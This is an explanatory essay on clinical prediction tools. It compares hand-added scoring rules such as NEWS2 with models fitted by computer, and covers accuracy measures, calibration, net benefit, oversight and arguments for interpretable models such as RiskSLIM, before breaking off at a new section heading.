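# Simple clinical scoring rules and learned models: accuracy, failure and oversight

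## What scoring rules and learned models are, and what it means to oversee them

A clinical scoring rule is a short published list of findings, each worth a fixed number of points, which a clinician can add up by hand. A learned model is a formula, usually too large to work out by hand, that a computer has fitted to past cases. Hospitals use both to estimate how likely a patient is to have some disease, or to get worse soon, so that staff can decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* reports that publications developing or validating such tools rose from 33 in 2001 to 4,354 in 2025. Choosing among the tools depends partly on accuracy and partly on oversight, meaning what a nurse, a hospital or a regulator would have to know, and be able to do, to notice that a tool had gone wrong.

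### One patient on the NEWS2 chart

NEWS2 is the second version of Britain's National Early Warning Score. An early warning score flags ward patients who are likely to need intensive care or to die soon. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, updated its 2012 original in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). NHS England recommends NEWS2 for adults across its hospitals and ambulance services.

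A nurse takes six measurements that wards take anyway and notes whether the patient needs extra oxygen. On the chart, the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), each measurement falls into a band worth 0 to 3 points, with more points the further it lies from normal. Extra oxygen adds 2. Take a patient who is alert and breathing room air, with a temperature of 38.4 °C and the other readings shown here:

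| Measurement | Reading | Band on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 22 | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 93% | 92–93% | 2 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 105 | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse (per minute) | 112 | 111–130 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 38.1–39.0 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **8** |

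A total of eight points calls for an emergency response. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out the steps for any total of 7 or more. The nurse immediately informs a doctor on the patient's medical team who is a specialist registrar (a senior doctor in training) or above. A team with critical care skills, including advanced airway management, assesses the patient. Staff monitor the vital signs continuously and consider moving the patient to a high-dependency or intensive care unit.

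None of these readings scores 3 points, the chart's score for an extreme value, so a rule triggered only by a single extreme value would have raised no alarm. This is the Royal College of Physicians' basic objection to such rules, because a patient can reach a total of 12 without one extreme reading.

The total still depends on a judgement about which of the chart's two oxygen saturation scales to use. The second scale is for patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure, whose lungs fail to clear carbon dioxide, usually because of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Doctors aim for a saturation of 88–92% in these patients because too much oxygen can harm them. On this scale, 93% on room air scores 0, so the same patient totals 6 and the response drops from emergency to urgent. A competent clinician has to choose the scale based on a blood gas test and record the choice in the notes.

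### Where the points come from

Someone also has to decide how many points each measurement earns. For NEWS, a committee decided that a pulse of 112 is worth 2 points and a temperature of 38.4 °C only 1. Its members compared the weights in scores that hospitals already used, looked at an analysis of hospital data and adjusted the weights using clinical opinion. The Royal College of Physicians concedes that their evidence was "very limited and far from optimal". Members of the committee then tested NEWS on 198,755 sets of vital signs from 35,585 admissions to a UK hospital. It did better than 33 rival scores at identifying patients who would have a cardiac arrest, go to intensive care unexpectedly or die within 24 hours. This test was not independent, but other groups have since reported favourable results in emergency departments, in ambulances and abroad.

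The other way of making points starts from data. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, expresses a patient's risk *p* as a sum:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a finding about the patient, such as age, or diabetes coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Each *b* is a coefficient that the computer estimates from past patients. *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of the outcome. To get a points list, developers pick a unit, divide every coefficient by it and round to whole numbers. *A method to construct a points system to predict cardiovascular disease* summarises a widely known version of this procedure, developed in the Framingham Heart Study, an American study of heart disease. In that version, developers sort a continuous measurement such as age into classes, represent each class by its midpoint, and count how far each class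 lies from a baseline.

Rounding can give the same points to risk factors with different effects. Lee, Koshiaris and colleagues (2025), in *Development and external validation of a risk prediction score (DASHI)*, used the records of 3.8 million patients in England to predict heart attacks, strokes and related events in the 28 days after a respiratory infection. They set 20 years of age as worth 2 points. Each year multiplied the odds by 1.07, so one point, or ten years, represents roughly a doubling of the odds. Heart failure multiplied the odds by 1.92 and gets 1 point. Diabetes multiplied them by only 1.49 but also rounds to 1 point. Being a former smoker multiplied them by 1.24, which rounds to 0 points.

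So the points list discards real differences between patients, but it ranked them almost as well as the full regression did. On a separate set of 2.6 million patients, the regression had an AUROC of 0.86 and the points score 0.85. The AUROC is the chance that a tool ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random one who does not. *Development and temporal validation of a clinical prediction score*, on blood clots after hip fracture surgery, reports a similar drop, from 0.83 to 0.81. Software such as *AutoScore* now automates the weighting and rounding.

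Producing a tool in this way is derivation, the first of three main stages in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*. The second is external validation, in which researchers test the tool on patients from a different place or time. Mansmann and Ön (2025) explain in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* that a check within the original population can show whether results are reproducible, but researchers need new patients to find out whether the tool works in other populations. The last stage is an impact study, which tests whether care improves when clinicians have the tool.

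Few tools get that far. In 2011, *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)* reported that most work stopped at derivation and very little reached an impact study. The field has improved somewhat since then. Of the publications from 2025 in the count above, 13.9% had an abstract that described an attempt at external validation, the highest share in any year. This figure is rough because it comes from a keyword search. When the reviewers read 90 papers from 2021 that seemed to report an external validation, they found that 18.9% only discussed one as future work. Validation studies are also spread unevenly across models. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* found external validations for 46% of the models it covered, but one of them, the Palliative Prognostic Index, had 16 such studies.

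The impact study matters because an accurate tool can still do harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, a model may predict that certain patients will do badly even with treatment, so doctors withhold the treatment. Those patients then do badly, which makes the model look accurate even though they are worse off than if nobody had consulted it.

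### How a computer fits a model

Fitting works in broadly the same way for all learned models. The computer starts from a formula with adjustable numbers, compares its predictions with what happened to past patients, and changes the numbers to shrink the error. Logistic regression is fitted this way too, often with the same measure of error as the largest neural networks. The methods differ in how much of the formula's shape people decide. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that in conventional regression, experts choose the predictors and specify how they combine. In machine learning, the computer works out most of this from the data.

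Boosted trees are a common choice for ordinary patient records (age, vital signs, blood results). A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no splits, such as whether the breathing rate is above 24 and then whether the patient is over 70, with a number at the end of each branch. One small tree predicts badly, so the computer fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on, often hundreds of times. The prediction is the sum of all the trees. Because the effect of each split depends on the splits before it, a pulse of 112 can count for more in one patient than in another without anyone having planned it. The early warning score eCART works this way. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, by Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, tested it across seven American hospitals.

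A scan or heart tracing arrives as thousands of numbers rather than a list of findings, so it needs a different kind of model. A neural network passes those numbers through successive layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's output and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The weights start out random. For every batch of training cases, an algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weight slightly to reduce that error. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, mention a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from tracings taken while the rhythm is normal, and it is hard to see what a points list for that task would contain.

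Language models are neural networks too. Developers first train them to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, rather than to predict patients' risk. A hospital team can then train the model further on its own clinical notes, labelled with known outcomes, or give the model a patient's notes and ask in words for the patient's risk. With the second method, nobody has fitted the model to that outcome. The model may return "15%", but the outcome may not occur in 15% of patients given that number, and rewording the question may change the number.

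This flexibility brings a risk of overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in the patients it was trained on. If the only three patients with some odd combination of blood results all recovered, a flexible model can treat the combination as protective. The main remedy is to train on more patients, and flexible models need many more. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which random forests, another method that combines many trees, needed over 20 times as many cases per candidate predictor as regression did. Regression models can overfit too, and in a 2023 review that Hu and colleagues also cite, 73% of them were developed on samples smaller than the recommended minimum.

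Underfitting is the opposite fault, where a tool is too simple to represent a real pattern. NEWS2, for example, gives 2 points for any amount of extra oxygen. A COVID-19 patient whose need rises from two litres a minute to fifteen is deteriorating fast, but the oxygen item stays at 2. The Royal College of Physicians' web page on the score, *The National Early Warning Score*, addresses this with a separate instruction that any increase in oxygen for these patients should prompt a call to a senior decision-maker.

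### Measuring accuracy

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have the condition that a tool is meant to detect. The tool flags 200 patients, 40 of whom have the condition. It therefore misses 10 patients who are ill, raises 160 false alarms and correctly leaves 790 patients unflagged.

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 790 of 950, or 83%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 of 200, or 20%, so four alarms in five are false. Van Calster and colleagues consider this value more relevant to clinicians than the other two, because a nurse knows that the alarm has gone off but not whether the patient is ill. The percentage of correct answers is a poor guide when illness is rare. This tool classifies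 830 of 1,000 patients correctly, but a tool that never flagged anybody would classify 950 correctly.

Those figures all change with the cut-off for raising an alarm, whereas the AUROC covers every cut-off. It is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, and it equals the ranking probability given earlier, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can have a high AUROC and still raise a great many false alarms. In the American hospitals, where 4.6% of stays included a deterioration, eCART had an AUROC of 0.895, but its positive predictive value was 17.3% at the cut-off that matched the sensitivity of a NEWS total of 5.

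Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, it also does not measure calibration, which is how well predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the problem with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then appear to need cancer surgery. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. DASHI predicted too many events in its external validation, where about 85 occurred for every 100 predicted.

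None of these measures takes account of what a mistake costs. Net benefit does. Vickers and colleagues introduced the method behind it in 2006, and *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula:

Net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *p*ₜ is the threshold, the risk at which a clinician would just decide to act. Acting at 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true one, so each false alarm counts for a ninth of a true positive. For the tool above:

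0.040 − 0.160 × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.022

That is equivalent to finding 22 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, and flagging everybody has one of about −0.056, so the tool beats both. But the result depends on the threshold. If staff would act only at a risk of 20% or more, each false alarm cancels out a quarter of a true positive, and the same 200 flags have a net benefit of zero. Statistics cannot determine which threshold is right. When ADNEX's developers consulted clinicians in different countries, reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%.

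Researchers often don't address these questions. Hu and colleagues note that of 71 studies in a 2019 review comparing regression with machine learning, 56 did not report calibration and only one reported clinical usefulness.

### Who oversees a tool, and how

Oversight happens at three levels, and each can catch errors that the others cannot. At the bedside, where a clinician has one patient and one output, the NEWS2 rules give the clinician considerable authority to depart from the score. Concern about a patient always overrides a low total. A clinician who thinks the total is too high should take the decision to a more senior colleague, and should record in the notes any reasons for not acting on a score. To use this authority well, the clinician needs some idea of how the score was reached. For the patient who scored 8, a nurse can see that 2 points came from the oxygen reading and check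 whether the probe has slipped. A nurse can't check a boosted-tree score this way unless its supplier adds an explanation, typically an after-the-fact estimate of how much each input contributed.

Hospital managers can see patterns across thousands of patients. They decide who answers alarms at night, whether staff are trained to respond, and whether there are enough of them for the number of alarms. They are also the people in a position to detect drift, the loss of accuracy as patients, treatments or record-keeping change after a tool is built. The original NEWS treated a single extreme reading as seriously as a total score of 5. Analysis of a large set of patient data, which no nurse could have gathered at one bedside, then showed that escalating care on single extreme readings would add 40% to the workload and find only 3% more of the patients who came to harm. The Royal College of Physicians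 downgraded that trigger in 2017.

Regulators decide which tools companies may sell and what evidence they must show first. When Edelson and colleagues published in October 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had indicated that AI early warning scores fall under its authority as medical devices, but it had cleared only two. The most widely available score, the Epic Deterioration Index, had gone through no formal vetting. Regulators and hospital purchasing committees also have to judge published studies. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a single tool for appraising studies of both regression and AI models.

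People at any of these levels can audit a tool by reading its logic, recomputing its outputs, or testing it on cases with known answers. Anyone who knew the physiology could find the worst flaw in the original NEWS by reading the printed chart. A patient with hypercapnic respiratory failure whose saturation was exactly on target would score 3 for low saturation and 2 for extra oxygen, and those 5 points were enough for an urgent alert. Staff might then be tempted to turn up the oxygen to lower the score. The second oxygen scale was added to fix this. Someone reading several hundred boosted trees would be unlikely to spot a similar flaw, and outsiders can't read the model at all if the company keeps it secret.

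Recomputing a score catches errors in carrying out the calculation. A person with the chart and the readings can recompute NEWS2 in half a minute. Recomputing a learned model's output requires the software version that was running at the time and the inputs as they were then. A match shows that the calculation was done correctly, but not whether it was a sensible calculation to use.

Testing a rule or model requires its outputs and the patients' outcomes, but not access to its logic. Edelson and colleagues used such data from 362,926 hospital stays to compare three proprietary AI scores with three public points scores. Testing also measures the error rate, which reading the logic cannot do. But it reveals only errors that occur in the test patients. A fault that affects one patient in a thousand barely changes an average, so people will look for it separately only if they already suspect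 it.

People who disagree about which tools to trust with high-stakes decisions mostly disagree about how much weight these checks deserve, and their positions fall into four groups. The first holds that a few points added by hand are accurate enough, and that anything more elaborate gains too little to justify the extra supervision. The second accepts a model fitted by computer, provided it is short enough for a person to read in full. The third objects to both because it thinks simple rules leave out too much of what hospitals know about a patient, which harms the patients the rules miss. The fourth disregards readability and trusts whichever tool performs best in rigorous testing on the kind of patients it will be used for.

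## The case that a few points added by hand are enough

This view starts from a finding in psychology, older than the electronic computer, that simple formulas usually predict outcomes at least as well as experts do when both use the same facts. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, collected the early evidence in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and Recht (2025) revisits it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*.

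### Formulas against experts

The earliest study Meehl found was on parole, by the sociologist Ernest Burgess in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and whether they had ever held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added up the scores, so his method was a points rule with equal weights. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Their predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for Burgess's method. Their predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for his method. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas Burgess's method classified everyone.

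Later reviews found much the same. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, counted nearly 100 comparisons in the social sciences, and in virtually all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 comparisons, which Recht also summarises, formulas were clearly better than clinicians in 46%, about level in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. Meehl accepted that an expert may know a decisive fact that the formula lacks, but he wanted to track the results of those exceptions too.

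Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition from judging predictions on average. Suppose 100 patients have identical recorded facts and 30 of them deteriorate. Anyone who must predict from those facts alone whether each patient will deteriorate does best by answering "no" for all 100. A clinician who varies the answer from patient to patient will do worse on average. If the future resembles the past, we can find the best answer by counting past cases.

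Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, went further than Meehl. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) calls a weighted sum "proper" if a computer has chosen the weights that best fit the outcome, and "improper" if the weights are equal, guessed or even random. His best-known example, retold in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026), subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often.

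The more serious evidence comes from studies that Dawes and a colleague collected in 1974. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers standardised the measurements before adding them up, rescaling each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Task | Human judges | Random weights, right direction | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
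|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients, 11 test scores) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (90 students, 10 measures) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers (111 students, 3 measures) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The judges were 29 clinical psychologists, 80 graduate students and a university admissions committee. The committee's figure covers only 23 of the 111 students. Equal weights did better than the average judge in all three tasks and better than regression in two. Five of the 29 psychologists did better than equal weights, but none did better than regression.

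Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing what to look at but poor at combining it, so one needs only to know "what variables to look at and then know how to add". In a study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did.

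### Three questions in a coronary care unit

Doctors at a rural hospital in Michigan had been sending about 90% of patients with suspected heart disease to the coronary care unit, although only a quarter of those admitted there had had a heart attack. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, gave trainee doctors a card of probabilities from a logistic regression in alternate weeks. Having the card made no difference to how often they sent patients to the unit. The odds of a patient going there had already fallen to about a sixth of what they had been at least six months earlier, after a departmental talk about the card. Just from learning about the card, the trainees had matched the best sensitivity and specificity it could offer.

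The doctors could hardly have memorised some 50 probabilities, so Green and Mehr suspected that they had learned which findings mattered. The two researchers then wrote a decision tree with three questions. A patient with a particular change on the heart tracing goes straight to the coronary care unit. Without that change, a patient whose main complaint is something other than chest pain goes to an ordinary monitored bed. The remaining patients go to one or the other depending on whether they have further warning signs.

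*Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training* (Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2009) reports that the tree sent more of the heart attack patients to the unit than the full card did, with comparatively few false alarms. This is encouraging, but the study had only 292 patients, all from one hospital, so the tree's lead over the card could easily be chance.

### Why the exact weights matter little

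It seems odd that random weights should work at all. The reason is that two totals built from the same findings, all pointing the same way, can hardly help rising and falling together. Take two standardised findings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that correlate at 0.3, and suppose the weights that best predict the outcome are 2 and 1. The best total is *B* = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, and the equal-weight total is *E* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. Then:

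- covariance of *B* and *E* = 2 + 1 + (3 × 0.3) = 3.9
- variance of *B* = 4 + 1 + (4 × 0.3) = 6.2
- variance of *E* = 1 + 1 + (2 × 0.3) = 2.6
- correlation of *B* and *E* = 3.9 / √(6.2 × 2.6) ≈ 0.97

Doubling one weight barely changes the total or the prediction. When *B* is the total with the best weights for two findings, the correlation of the equal-weight total *E* with the outcome is exactly 0.97 times *B*'s. If *B* correlates with the outcome at 0.50, *E* does so at 0.49. Even if the best weights were 1 and 0, so that the second finding was useless, *E* would still correlate with *B* at 0.81.

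Statisticians call this the flat maximum, because accuracy changes little near the best weights. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, derives a lower bound on the correlation between an equal-weight total and any other weighted total. The bound comes from averaging each finding's correlations with all the findings, including its correlation of 1 with itself. If no weight is negative, the correlation between the two totals is at least the smallest of these averages. The bound is loose for the pair above, at only 0.65, but it rises towards 1 as the findings become more strongly correlated. The small whole-number weights on a chart like NEWS2 are usually closer to the best weights than equal weights would be, which fits the tiny loss from rounding in DASHI.

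Even with a correlation of 0.97, *B* and *E* will place some patients on opposite sides of a cut-off. If both totals follow a bell curve and a ward flags the top 5% on each, about one in five of the patients flagged by *B* will not be flagged by *E*. Most of these patients are close to the cut-off, so the average harm is small, though particular patients still bear it.

### When adding up fails

The result depends on knowing whether each finding should raise or lower the score. If the best weights are 2 and −1, adding the two findings lowers the correlation with the best-weighted total from 0.97 to 0.41. Subtracting the second finding instead raises it to 0.91.

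Equal weights do worse when two findings both raise the risk but seldom occur together. If the correlation between the findings is −0.8 and the best weights are 2 and 1, the equal-weight total correlates with the best-weighted total at only 0.71. Selection can produce this pattern. If a unit admits patients who are high on either finding, its inpatients who are low on one will tend to be high on the other, even if the two are unrelated in the general population.

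Interactions, where the effect of one finding depends on another, reduce the accuracy of a simple sum less than one might expect. In an experiment that Dawes describes, the experimenters calculated the value of each ellipse by multiplying its size, shape and greyness in pairs and adding the products. An equally weighted sum of the three features still correlated with that value at 0.97, because more of any feature never lowered the value.

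A simple total cannot handle a finding that changes direction, as oxygen saturation does in the patients who need NEWS2's second scale. In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) says he thinks patterns so complicated that a weighted sum fails altogether are very rare in real data. He suggests this is because people choose predictors that they already expect to be higher in one group than in the other.

### Small samples and overlapping findings

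Weights fitted to a small sample can overfit, whereas equal weights don't have to be estimated. Dawes puts the break-even point at around 15 to 20 cases per predictor, below which equal weights tend to do better on new cases. The table above fits this pattern. Regression was less accurate than equal weights in the study of grades, which had nine students per measure, but much more accurate in the study of psychiatric patients, which had 78 patients per test score.

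Flexible models need far more patients than short scores do, and even a short score may do worse on new patients than on the original ones. *Evaluation of Chest Pain in Primary Care Patients* recommends a rule that gives one point for each of five findings, including pain that gets worse with exercise and the patient's belief that the pain comes from the heart. A rival score had identified 83 of 85 patients with coronary artery disease, but on German data its sensitivity fell to 86%, with a specificity of 47%, and it had no clear advantage over the five-point rule.

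The view also assumes that a few findings carry most of the signal. Hand has an idealised model of why they might. Suppose each of *d* findings correlates at *τ* with the outcome and at *ρ* with every other finding. Together they explain this share of the variation in the outcome:

*R*² = *dτ*² / (1 + (*d* − 1)*ρ*)

If both correlations are 0.5, one finding explains 25%, three explain 37.5% and ten explain 45%, and no number of them can explain more than 50%. The tenth finding is as informative as the first when taken alone, but the other nine already supply most of its information. This is a good argument against adding another blood test that tracks the last one, but not against adding a source of information that overlaps little with the rest, as a scan might.

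If a few findings are enough, a rule can be short enough for doctors to remember and use on any ward, even one without usable electronic records. Wegwarth and colleagues describe a rule for children with pneumonia that reserves one class of antibiotics for those over three who have had a fever for more than two days. The rule identified 72% of the infections that need those drugs, compared with 75% for a scoring system that doctors had to look up in a table.

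### Hand's ten data sets

Hand compared simple formulas with sophisticated ones. He picked ten public data sets at random, searched the literature for the lowest error rate on each, and compared it with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that, like a points rule, weights each measurement and adds up the results. On a set of breast cancer data, always guessing the more common class was wrong 34.5% of the time, linear discriminant analysis 3.8% and the best method 2.6%. Linear discriminant analysis therefore achieved (34.5 − 3.8) / (34.5 − 2.6), or 96%, of the best method's improvement over guessing. Across the ten sets this share ranged from 85% to 100%, and on a set of heart disease data linear discriminant analysis tied with the best method.

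Jerome Friedman, a statistician who helped develop boosted trees, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. In *Comment* (2006), he points out that the old method made at least 45% more errors than the best one in more than half of the data sets, and that the consequences depend on errors. On the breast cancer data, the old method's error rate of 3.8% means 46% more mistakes than the best method's 2.6%. This seems the better comparison for patients, since a missed tumour does the same harm however many errors guessing would have produced.

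Hand concedes that a small gain could matter in medical screening, but he argues that the gain may be an illusion if the tool is used on patients who differ from those it was built on. He had shown something similar with bank loans. A decision tree clearly outperformed the linear method at first, but its advantage had started to shrink by about the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have used the tree much before then, because it had to wait two years to learn who had repaid.

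Friedman doubts that older methods are any safer from drift. Developers can stop a modern model from fitting its training data too closely. He also expects drift to be worse in consumer finance than in science. Medicine probably falls between the two, since physiology is fairly stable but referral habits change. Holte is otherwise sympathetic to Hand, but adds in *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006) that analysts can sometimes compare tools fairly even when they don't know how common the condition will be or how serious each kind of mistake will be.

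### From beating experts to matching learned models

Hand's linear method still used exact weights fitted by a computer. The evidence for adding up points without such fitting comes mainly from Dawes, and most of his comparisons were between formulas and people. They show that a formula beats intuition, but a boosted-tree model is also a formula. Recht's explanation of Meehl's result gives no reason to prefer short rules either. If the best prediction is the outcome rate among patients with the same recorded facts, a hospital with enough records should predict better by using more facts to divide its patients into smaller groups, which a short list prevents.

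Dawes's own table also suggests that regression does better than equal weights when there is enough data. In the study with the most data per predictor, equal weights scored 0.34, closer to the psychologists' 0.28 than to regression's 0.46. Samples have also grown since 1979. DASHI's developers had data on 3.8 million patients, and with that many, noise in the estimated weights is little reason to prefer equal ones, except for very rare outcomes.

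Another problem with judging tools by correlation is that it mostly measures whether they put people in the right order. Dawes defended it on the grounds that most social decisions are about choosing the best from a group. Choosing which of six patients gets the one intensive care bed is that kind of decision, but a doctor deciding whether one patient's risk is high enough to justify a drug needs a probability. A total score doesn't provide one until someone has worked out from data what risk each total corresponds to, and Friedman expects flexible methods to do distinctly better where the probabilities themselves matter.

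Supporters of short scoring rules can reply that a rule is good enough if a learned model would improve on it too little to justify the software, the data feeds and the staff to monitor them. They can cite reviews that found little or no advantage for machine learning over regression. They can also borrow a complaint from Dawes, whose critics kept suggesting that better experts would beat his formulas but never produced any. A hospital is entitled to ask a supplier for proof that a learned model beats the existing rule on that hospital's own patients.

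A simple score added by hand is a reasonable default for a ward with poor records or a condition with few past cases. The case for it is much weaker where a large hospital system has already compared the rule with a learned model and found that the rule performed worse. It hardly applies to scans and heart tracings unless a person has first translated them into findings that can be scored.

### What remains to supervise

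If experts are good at making observations but poor at combining them, supervisors of a points rule should spend most of their time checking the observations. Redoing the sum takes seconds and needs no help from a supplier. A senior nurse can check that a colleague counted the breathing rate rather than guessing it. In the chest pain rule, one point depends on whether the patient thinks the pain comes from the heart, so the total can change depending on how the doctor asks the question.

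Neither check will reveal that the points themselves are wrong. A guideline body has to correct those, as the Royal College of Physicians did when it downgraded the trigger for single extreme readings. The equal-weights result suggests that such a committee should worry less about exact points than about leaving out an important finding, scoring one in the wrong direction or setting the alarm threshold badly, all of which can do real harm. Moving a pulse band from 2 points to 1 will usually change little, provided the committee adjusts the threshold to match. To find the more serious faults, the committee needs good records of totals and outcomes from many hospitals, even for a rule simple enough to print on a card.

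## The case for models fitted by computer but short enough to read

A hospital that distrusts points assigned by a committee can let a computer choose them and still insist on a model short enough to read. The computer weighs the factors, which people do badly, and people can still check the result. Such a model is interpretable, meaning that a person can read and follow all of it. Users cannot follow a black-box model, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case against black boxes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

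### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that a model can be both accurate and readable. When the data are a table of meaningful measurements, such as age, blood pressure and past diagnoses, she finds that short models often do about as well as neural networks or boosted trees. Reading a model also helps analysts improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The significant improvements came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and fitting the models again.

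She then argues against the usual remedy for a black box, which is to add an explanation afterwards, normally a simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box. If the two models agree only 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

An explanation can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race. If it uses age and criminal history in a non-linear way, race could help a linear model predict the scores just because race is correlated with what the model misses.

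Her next point is about input errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). For a chart with seven entries, like NEWS2, it would be 7%. This is an argument against long lists of inputs, and it applies less to hospital software that takes its inputs straight from the record. Secrecy does a different kind of harm, because users can't tell what a score has already taken into account. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current offence is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it properly. Similarly, a doctor with a worrying scan and a secret risk score can't tell whether the score already reflects the scan.

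Rudin concludes that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to use a black box. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems more workable, because a supplier can't prove that no good interpretable model exists but can report the best one it found.

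### How RiskSLIM chooses the points

Rudin's proposals depend on having a good way to make short models. Developers usually fit a regression and round the coefficients. RiskSLIM, the method that Ustun and Rudin (2016) present in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, searches directly among whole-number points for those that minimise:

(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)) + *C* × (number of findings used)

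Here *n* is the number of patients, *s*ᵢ is patient *i*'s total, including a fixed baseline, and *y*ᵢ is +1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The developers limit the points for each finding, for example to whole numbers from −5 to 5.

The first part is the logistic loss, the measure of error that ordinary logistic regression uses. It penalises confident mistakes. A patient given a 12% risk of a seizure adds 2.1 to the sum if the seizure happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. The second part adds a penalty, *C*, for each finding in the score, so a finding stays only if it lowers the average loss by more than *C*.

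The hard part is the number of candidates. With 87 possible findings, there are about 500 trillion ways to choose six and give each a non-zero number of points from −5 to 5. RiskSLIM avoids trying them all:

1. Computing the loss is slow because it involves every patient. The algorithm therefore works with a rough version, built from flat planes that touch the true loss from below.
2. It takes a region of possible scores and minimises the rough version there, allowing fractional points. The rough version is never higher than the true loss, so no whole-number score in the region can do better than this minimum.
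3. If the minimum is already worse than the best whole-number score found so far, the algorithm discards the whole region.
4. If the minimum falls on whole numbers, the algorithm computes the true loss there, keeps the score if it is the best yet, and adds a plane at that point to improve the rough version. Otherwise it splits the region in two and repeats the process.

Once the algorithm has ruled out a better score in every remaining region, it has proved that no permitted score fits the training patients more closely than the best one found. If that score still predicts badly, the developers know that the problem is the limits they set or their data, not the search.

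Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with rounded regressions on six public data sets, allowing at most five findings. RiskSLIM had the best AUROC on five and the best calibration on five. On a set of 961 mammograms, equal weights ranked patients just as well (AUROC 0.842 against 0.843), but their predicted risks were off by 8.5 percentage points on average, compared with 5.0 for RiskSLIM. On census data about who earns a high income, the errors were 25.4 and 2.6 points. This fits the earlier finding that exact weights matter little for ranking, and shows that they matter more when a doctor needs a probability. But the comparison covered only ways of making point scores, not boosted trees or neural networks, so it doesn't test Rudin's claim that short models can match them.

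### A score for seizures

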